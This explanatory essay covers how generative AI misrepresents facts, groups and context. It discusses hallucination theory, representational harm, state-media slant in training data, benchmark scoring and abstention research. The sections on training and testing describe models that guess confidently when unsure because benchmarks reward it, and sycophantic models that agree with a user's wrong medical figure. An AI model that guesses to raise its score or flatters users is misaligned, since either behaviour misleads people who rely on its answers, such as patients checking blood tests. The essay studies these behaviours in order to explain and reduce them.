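# How generative AI misrepresents people, facts and context, and what harm follows when its outputs are trusted

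## What it means for a model's output to misrepresent its subject

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. An output misrepresents its subject when it gives a false or skewed picture of a fact, a source, a person, a group or a place. A chatbot that states the wrong dose of a medicine does this, and so does an image generator that draws every nurse as a young woman. Some outputs contain no false statement but mislead through missing context, which is the omission of a condition, date, source, dispute or limit that would change what the reader concludes.

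Many people now get information from generative AI, some without choosing to. Google places a generated summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a survey in which 46 percent of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. Shao suspects the real share is higher because people often don't recognise AI in the products they use.

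### How the models produce text and pictures

A text model, or large language model, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts each next token well from the tokens before it, using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. None of these steps looks up a fact. Much of the output is true because much of the training text was true, but a likely sentence can still be false. Researchers use the term hallucination for a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

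Many image generators work by diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, each guided by the words of the request. Other generators predict a picture piece by piece, much as a text model predicts tokens. Either way, the request leaves most of the picture undefined. "A doctor at a desk" doesn't specify the doctor's sex or the country, so the model fills in these details from patterns in its training pictures.

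After this first stage, a text model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of competing answers. This later training affects the model's tone, what it refuses to do and how readily it expresses uncertainty. It can also make answers more accurate, though raters who cannot spot an error may reward a confident mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes newer "reasoning systems", which use extra computing power to generate intermediate steps before the final answer and perform better, particularly in mathematics, coding and science.

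A chatbot without web access answers from memory, using what training left in its internal numbers. A chatbot with retrieval fetches web pages or documents when asked a question, adds their text to the model's input and has the model write from them. This gives the model newer information and the reader links to follow. In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) point out that the model also takes over the reader's work of judging whether a page is relevant and trustworthy, and of considering the context of the passage it uses. They compare the result to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes along. Even a sentence copied exactly can mislead without the page around it. They expect worse distortion when a model answers from memory alone.

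Retrieval removes some errors but allows others. Shao gives the example of an AI Overview that, in February 2025, repeated a story about microscopic bees powering computers from a real source that had published it as an April Fool's joke. In other cases, the source does not support the statement. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked that support.

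### Three wrong answers to one question

A common blood test measures ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells. Suppose a laboratory sets the upper limit of normal at 40 units per litre for men and 32 for women (these numbers are invented). Someone asks a chatbot, "My ALT is 36. Is that normal?"

The chatbot might answer yes and give an upper limit of 60 as the reason. That figure is false, and anyone with the laboratory's reference sheet can catch the error.

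The model might instead reply that the limit is 40 for men and 32 for women. Both figures are right, but the reply leaves out that other laboratories may use different limits and that a person can have serious liver disease with a normal result. A man who has felt ill for months might read it, feel reassured and skip his follow-up appointment.

Or it might reply that 36 is below the limit of 40, that laboratories vary, that a normal result does not rule out liver disease, and that anyone who feels unwell should see a doctor. This is a careful answer for a man, but 36 is high for a woman at that laboratory. The mistake could be classed as missing context, since mentioning the patient's sex would have fixed it. It deserves separate treatment because the errors caused by defaulting to a male patient affect only women.

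According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, a Guardian investigation found that the AI Overview for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" did not account for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Google removed the summary for that search and for a similar one. It also said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, objected that the bold list of numbers made it easy for readers to miss that these might be the wrong numbers for their test, and that the summaries did not warn that someone with serious disease can get normal results. Google and Hebditch can both be right, because a patient can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate, well-sourced figures.

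Tests also differ in which of these errors they detect. Scoring answers against a key of correct figures catches the limit of 60, but it passes an answer that gives both limits without any context. If the key contains only the men's limit, it also passes an answer that assumes the patient is a man. Checking each statement against the page it cites can miss the same problems. A checklist of caveats catches the missing context, but it catches the male default only if the list includes sex. Sending the question once from a man and once from a woman reveals that default, but a system that told both of them 60 would appear fair. Results also depend on the wording of the search. After Google's removals, slightly altered searches such as "lft reference range" still brought up an AI Overview.

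A skew in generated images may be visible only across many of them. One image of a liver patient as a middle-aged man is not inaccurate, but if a hundred requests for a liver patient all return middle-aged men, the set gives a false idea of who gets liver disease.

Readers seem more alert to invented facts than to a wrong default. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) presented 960 people in the United States with scenarios drawn from real incidents. Participants widely recognised failures that are visible in the output, such as hallucination, but often missed those that start earlier, in how developers collect and use data. This suggests, but does not prove, that a reader who double-checks the 40 may not think to ask whose limit it is.

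### Harm from how a group is depicted

Representational harm is harm done by how a group is depicted. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished it from allocational harm, in which a system unfairly denies members of a group a good or service, such as a loan or a job. Much of the early work on fairness in machine learning had concerned allocational harm, but many systems don't allocate anything. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of software that labels images, explains that the outputs of such systems can still affect what people believe about a social group, and so the group's standing in society.

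Crawford brought the idea to a large audience in a keynote at that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Gizmodo reported her examples: Google Photos had labelled Black people as gorillas, and Latanya Sweeney had found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer might turn an applicant away after seeing such an advertisement, which would be an allocational harm, but Crawford held that linking Blackness with crime also does damage outside hiring.

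Three years later, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) checked how researchers were using these ideas. For *Language (Technology) is Power*, they read 146 papers on "bias" in language software and compared each paper's stated motive with what it measured. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others justified work on stereotypes by citing hypothetical later effects that nobody had measured, such as effects on the filtering of job applications. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to say what behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, and to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. Their reason was that language helps keep social hierarchies in place, because people use it to label groups and pass on beliefs about them.

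That still leaves the question of what to count. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, borrow from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who separated what an utterance does from what it brings about. "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request; what it brings about is that the salt arrives. On this view stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are things an output does, and harm is what follows:

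- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike in some trait and different from other people, and makes the trait a mark of belonging. It can be flattering, as with the myth of the "model minority".
- Demeaning disempowers a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a test of membership.
- Erasing flattens differences that matter socially, or denies that a group exists.

The answer that reads every ALT result against the men's limit comes closest to erasing.

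Researchers disagree about whether a stereotyped answer does harm if it changes nobody's beliefs or feelings. Corvi and colleagues hold that an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy as soon as the system generates it, while effects on beliefs and feelings may come then or later. They contrast this with a 2024 taxonomy by Chien and Danks, which locates the harm in people's psychological states. An evaluator can count stereotyped outputs without settling the question, as long as nobody mistakes the count for a measure of effect. Corvi and colleagues note that one harm on an earlier list, reduced participation in public debate, cannot be measured from outputs alone and needs studies of human behaviour over time. Their scheme also covers only language and judges particular outputs, so the hundred pictures of middle-aged men would need a different measure.

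### The warnings of 2021

Before chatbots built on large language models had reached the general public, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the web text used to train these models over-represents people who already hold privileged positions. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, was trained on pages linked from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Their larger point was that people interpret language by imagining a speaker who means something and answers for it, and that they do the same with fluent text from a model, although it has no such speaker. The "parrot" of the title is a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

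In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) listed 21 risks in six areas and marked each as observed or anticipated. The areas included false and misleading information, and discrimination, exclusion and toxic language. They also anticipated problems from missing context. For example, whether "the sun is shining" is true depends on who says it, where and when, and training text does not include that information. They concluded that larger models alone would not fully solve the problem of false statements.

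Both papers describe models that lacked retrieval and the reasoning steps of current systems, and parts of the papers are out of date. Models can now look up today's weather with a web search. Shao cites a test in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6 percent of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus. The parrot image is also a poor guide to what current systems can do in mathematics or programming. The argument about readers is less dated because it does not depend on the model being bad. If anything, people have more reason to trust what a model says when it is more fluent and accurate.

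### Why trust belongs in the problem

If the person with the ALT of 36 believes the claim that "the upper limit is 60", they may be diagnosed late, whereas checking the laboratory's sheet and dismissing the claim would take only a minute. This kind of error does harm when someone believes it, so an error rate alone is not enough to judge how much damage a system does. Weidinger and colleagues even suggested that a model that is right 99 percent of the time could be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people would rely on it more.

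Mitra and colleagues doubt that users diligently check the cited pages. Liver UK (2026), a charity that has joined a call for government safety standards on AI health information, likewise says that people often get health answers from chatbots and searches without visiting the source websites. These worries are informed, but researchers would need to observe real users to learn how common the habit is.

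Other harms don't require the user to trust the output. Bender and colleagues note that a demeaning stereotype can hurt a reader from the group it describes, whether or not the text is labelled as AI output. Someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour may laugh off an invented fraud conviction, then forward it as a curiosity to a person who believes it. The person harmed doesn't have to trust the output either. In an older case that Bender and colleagues recount, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

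Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed someone who had not been using the system. Malicious use was a prevalent cause, however, and it is a different problem from a model misleading its own user. The databases also record single events that someone thought worth reporting, so they will tend to miss a patient reassured by a wrong number or a stereotype that builds up over years. The study therefore shows that harm to non-users is real and important, but it cannot show what share of all harm it makes up.

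Anyone judging a particular system does best to start with the cause, because a number garbled in a summary and a male default absorbed from training text need different tests. Those tests show how often each failure occurs. The next step is to examine reliance, meaning who believes the answers and who checks them, though a demeaning portrayal or a false accusation may do harm even if the user doesn't believe it. Only then is it possible to estimate the consequences, such as a patient skipping an appointment or a group being repeatedly caricatured. The consequences guide the choice of remedies, which may fix one failure and not another. Better retrieval, for example, may correct the garbled number but leave the male default unchanged. Responsibility comes last because it depends partly on who could have prevented the harm and how easily.

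## Why language models state falsehoods

In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none replied "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper that revises their September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

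They argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors on certain kinds of fact even if the training text contains no mistakes. Later training could remove many of these errors, they say, but developers judge models by tests on which guessing scores better than admitting ignorance.

### Why a model trained on true text still errs

A model could avoid stating falsehoods by answering every question with "I don't know" or by repeating one true sentence forever. But it would then be bad at predicting text, and the first stage of training rewards prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore ask what errors to expect when a base model (a model that has had only this first stage of training) predicts text well.

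They connect generating text to an easier task, which is telling valid statements from invalid ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the number of possible errors, count the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, and as rejecting it otherwise. With V as the number of valid statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

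error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test it gets wrong. V/E is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training text above it.

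The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Accepting a false statement adds 1/(2E) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates that statement with a probability of more than 1/E, over twice as much. The other mistake is rejecting true statements. If the rejected ones make up 30 percent of the training text, they add 15 percentage points to the misclassification rate, since valid statements are only half of the test. A calibrated model must also put about 30 percent of its own output below the threshold. True statements can make up very little of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, so nearly all of it is false.

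The lower bound given by the inequality can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on half of the test, and δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, and the true rate of 364/365 also rounds to 99.7 percent.

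Much depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it should be, because if a model put too much or too little probability above the threshold, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, and training tends to make that kind of correction. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

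### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spelling and grammar from incorrect, even in examples it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, and its error rate depends on how many birthdays the training text leaves out.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this kind of gap, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is 20/100, the share of sightings that were one-offs. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass.

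Now suppose that 20 percent of the birthday mentions in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By the same reasoning, about 20 percent of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. For these, the model can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, or abstain, and a calibrated base model abstains only about as often as its training text does. A base model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once help estimate this error rate, but the model may have memorised them. The unavoidable errors concern the birthdays missing from the training text.

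The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. If s is the share of one-off facts and N the number of training examples, then with at least 99 percent probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the corrections for birthdays subtract about 2 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18 percent. With a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8 percent. The 20 percent figure is therefore an approximation for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly s.

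Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because every capital appears many times in their training data. Most book and article titles also appear repeatedly, since authors publicise their work, yet invented references were a prominent early form of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because they store information less reliably than a database of titles would. The way a model receives text can also cause errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. It receives text as tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

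### Tests that reward guessing

Later training can deliberately break calibration and teach the model to abstain, so the inequality does not mean that a finished chatbot must state falsehoods. According to Kalai and colleagues, this training has reduced hallucination but not ended it, largely because of how researchers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores better on average by guessing, however unsure it is. For example, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points, compared with zero for abstaining.

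Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might rate it below an answer with factual errors. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, because it abstained on the other 63.2 percent. O4-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, despite giving more than three times as many wrong answers. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

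Exams for people have long dealt with this by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t), where t is a chosen level of confidence. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero when p(1−t) is greater than (1−p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling pt leaves p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t.

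With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the preprint has 2, a misprint). Someone who is 80 percent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 percent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. At exactly 75 percent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the test should tell the model the penalty, which they call an open rubric, and that existing popular benchmarks should adopt this practice. They want to change those benchmarks because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test while competing on accuracy elsewhere. Stating the penalty also removes the need to agree on one correct level of caution, since a good model would adjust to it, guessing freely when there is no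 penalty and holding back when a wrong answer loses 9 points.

To see how this would affect incentives, they tested a simple safeguard on four models. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives SimpleQA scores as ordinary accuracy, with no penalty for errors.

| Model | Scoring not stated | Not stated, with safeguard | Scoring stated | Stated, with safeguard |
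|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

When the question does not state the scoring, adding the safeguard lowers accuracy on all four models, although it also reduces wrong answers. When the scoring is stated, accuracy rises slightly instead, partly because the safeguard itself changes. If the model is told that errors carry no penalty, it picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The comparison with a 1-point penalty for errors matters more for hallucination. In that comparison, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also helped the other three models.

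The experiment shows that open rubrics would stop punishing developers for using such a safeguard. It doesn't show that a model developed under them would abstain properly when an ordinary user asks a question, since users seldom state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not train models under different scoring rules to measure how much hallucination the usual rule causes. An instruction alone did not make the models cautious enough. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

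### Errors and slant in the training text

The theory so far assumes that the training text is true, but real text contains mistakes that a base model can reproduce. Kalai and colleagues mention this problem as "garbage in, garbage out" but leave it out of their mathematics. A model will probably get a birthday right if it appears a hundred times in the training text, but it also learns myths that are repeated that often. An open rubric offers little protection against these myths, because the model may assign them a high probability and so have no reason to abstain.

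The same can happen with a slant that someone put into the text on purpose. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also in *Nature*, reports six studies, five of them about China, of whether government control of the press affects what commercial models write about governments.

The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for passages from 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with this material, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government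 or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of the material.

Companies keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for signs of memorisation. The researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them. This was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the Chinese web.

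In the third study, the researchers took Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or general Chinese web text. All three made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy, while the version trained on general web text called it an autocracy.

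The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, and about half the time for other subjects. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users. The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

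Together the studies make a strong case that state media shapes what models write, though each has gaps. Only the third shows cause and effect, and it used a small model whose training may not resemble that of a commercial one. In the other studies, Chinese text might favour China for reasons unrelated to state control, and countries differ in more than press freedom. The main audits also used older models, although Waight and colleagues replicated three of the studies with newer ones. The audits measure which of two answers is more favourable, which does not show which is more accurate, since an English answer can also be slanted.

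The supply of free text adds to the problem. Waight and colleagues note that publishers of high-quality material are making it harder to access, while state-owned outlets often have no paywall. If reliable sources cover a topic only behind a paywall, or not at all, every page available for training may be unreliable, leaving the model no competing account to learn from. Searching the web when a user asks a question doesn't help if it finds only those pages. This follows from how the systems work, but the study did not test such topics separately. Waight and colleagues do expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. A small additional study of vaccine schedules suggested that public health bodies can influence models in the same way, so the effect can also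 spread sound information.

### Training on what people prefer

Human ratings can introduce falsehoods that the training text did not contain. If raters prefer to be told they are right, training on their ratings makes the model sycophantic: it agrees with users at the expense of the truth. Someone might write, "My ALT is 55, but that's fine because the limit is 60, right?" A sycophantic model may say yes, even if it would give the correct limit when asked neutrally. Rewarding the model for declining to answer when uncertain would not fix this error, because the model could have given the right answer.

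*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites two sets of experiments on which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user, or is persuasively written, to a true one. Nirman and colleagues (2024) reported that many users preferred a falsehood stated confidently or without a warning to an explicit admission of ignorance. If raters share that preference, their ratings push a model to answer rather than admit ignorance, as accuracy tests do.

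Ratings have also made models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that later training, including training on ratings, makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Ratings probably work better against falsehoods most raters would recognise, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, than against errors few would check, such as the wrong birthday for a stranger.

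### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers argue that no amount of better data or training can eliminate hallucination. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call it an intrinsic limit that no present architecture or scale can overcome. The theorem behind this claim is valid but much narrower than it sounds.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that for any class of language models that can be listed 0, 1, 2 and so on, there is a set of correct answers that makes every model hallucinate. The paper treats a model as a computable function that takes in text and always returns some text. A second function, the "ground truth", assigns exactly one correct output to every input, and a hallucination is any mismatch between the two. The proof uses a diagonal argument. All possible questions are numbered in the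 same way as the models. The correct answer to question 0 is chosen to differ from model 0's output, the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's output, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

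The proof shows that, for some set of correct answers, every model on the list would get at least one wrong. But it constructs those answers to contradict the models, and it does not imply that the facts of history or medicine contradict them in the same way. It also allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else.

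A model can hallucinate on infinitely many questions and still do so rarely, for example if it fails only on questions more than a million words long. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero even where the inevitability theorem holds. Their result requires enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Real training data may fall well short of this, as it does for obscure birthdays. They argue that hallucinations in that case are due to the data or the algorithm rather than a law of computation.

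A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid hallucinating more simply. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. This is consistent with their inequality because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text. Its δ, which measures miscalibration, is large, so the minimum error rate that the inequality guarantees can drop to zero. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

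Abstaining reduces a system's coverage, and mathematics limits how much coverage is possible without errors. Imamura considers formal theories of arithmetic rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. Such a theory can prove some statements and refute others. No computer program that always gives a response can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all the rest. A program that never errs on these statements must therefore abstain on some that the theory settles. Simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone, have no such limit. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

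### Why models answer when they should abstain

To be useful, a chatbot has to answer some questions and abstain on others. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of ten open models to find out why they often answer when they should abstain. They used questions that have no definitive answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared the scores of the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. On average, the answer token scored higher for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

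Yet the models' internal state did contain information about which questions were unanswerable. The answer's lead over the abstention was usually smaller for those questions. In a pair with one answerable and one unanswerable question, the size of this lead correctly identified the unanswerable one about 81 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues then adjusted the strength of individual components and traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5 percent of them in a typical model. Components in earlier layers push towards answering, while others in later layers push towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

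Turning up the later components hardly reduced the number of unwarranted answers. A small added program that read the activity of both groups chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models alone, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. These models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the gains also appeared in models of up to 35 billion. The largest commercial systems may work differently. The birthday theorem explains why a model lacks the right date, and this finding helps explain why a model gives a date anyway despite internal signs that it lacks the right one. Training that rewards guessing could produce this imbalance, although the study did not compare models trained under different scoring rules.

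The form of a question also seems to affect whether a model abstains. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about video, suggests that they abstain more readily when something looks out of place, such as a ball that lands outside both bins, than when a scene looks normal but lacks the necessary information, as with tumbling dice. Yes-or-no questions and small counts also seemed to discourage abstention. The paper presents these as hypotheses, but the effect of yes-or-no questions fits the scoring argument, since a blind guess at one is right about half the time.

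Training a model to abstain more often is not enough if it then declines questions it could have answered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning, which changes the model, with a separate selector that shows or withholds the model's answer. The paper uses two sets of factual questions and distinguishes progress in selecting answers from evidence that abstention is reliable across datasets.

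## Testing whether answers are accurate

Published failure rates for AI answers range from under 1 percent to 90 percent. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 0.6 to 5.7 percent for five of its models, three from the GPT-5 generation and two older, on tests that ask for long factual answers, with web browsing switched on. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50 to 90 percent of the models' statements were not fully supported by the sources they cited. That evaluation counts a true statement with a poor citation as a failure, even though it is not a hallucination.

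Much of the spread in reported error rates comes from testers' choices about which questions to ask, what to accept as the truth and what to divide the failures by. Suppose a clinic asks a chatbot 100 questions about blood tests, and it gets 80 right, gets 5 wrong and declines the other 15. The clinic could report four different figures from the same responses. The chatbot failed to answer 20 percent of the questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to 5 percent, and 5.9 percent of the answers it attempted were wrong (5 out of 85). Some benchmarks would also give it a hallucination rate of 25 percent, because they divide the 5 wrong answers by the 20 questions it did not answer correctly.

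### What a model knows without searching

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of how much a model knows and how often it guesses, from a company that tests AI models. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer in their own words and cannot search the web. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with a reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The company then calculates three measures:

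- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, which includes partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining neither raises nor lowers it.

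The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model did not get right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the original version of the benchmark and found an accuracy of 67.2 percent and a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 24 percent of all questions, which is 72.6 percent of the 32.8 percent it did not get right. It abstained on 6.6 percent of all questions, and the remaining 2.4 percent were presumably partial answers.

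The table compares three versions of the model. The figures for wrong answers and for "neither" (partial answers and abstentions combined) are calculated from the published scores, as are the first two net scores and the last hallucination rate.

| Model | Benchmark version | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% | 43 |
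| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | About 57% | 67 |

The hallucination rate rose by nine percentage points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but the share of questions answered wrongly rose by less than two points. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions and got more right and more wrong, so the net score stayed level. Someone who saw only the hallucination rate would think the model had become much less reliable.

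Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. They gave wrong answers to at most 4 percent of the questions, whatever their accuracy, compared with about 12 percent for Fable 5.2. But a low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. If the name gives its size, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, too few to store many obscure facts, so its low rate probably comes from declining most questions.

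Which model is better depends on how much damage a wrong answer does. A hypothetical model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4 percent would be wrong on 2 percent of all questions. If a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, as in the net score, this model scores 48 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the two are almost equal, at 44 and 43. If it loses 9 points, the hypothetical model scores 32 and Fable 5.2 scores −29. A trivia app and a drug information service could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

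Models have improved a great deal on this benchmark. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best net scores were slightly above zero, and the lowest hallucination rate was over 25 percent. The company has since added questions, corrected some and dropped those that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so it warns against comparing scores across the two versions directly. However, most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test cannot explain the improvement.

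Dropping easy questions also makes the benchmark a poor guide to how often a model errs in everyday use. People ask for the capital of France as well as for obscure points of tax law, and many chatbots can search the web. The results are more useful for comparing models or seeing how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge.

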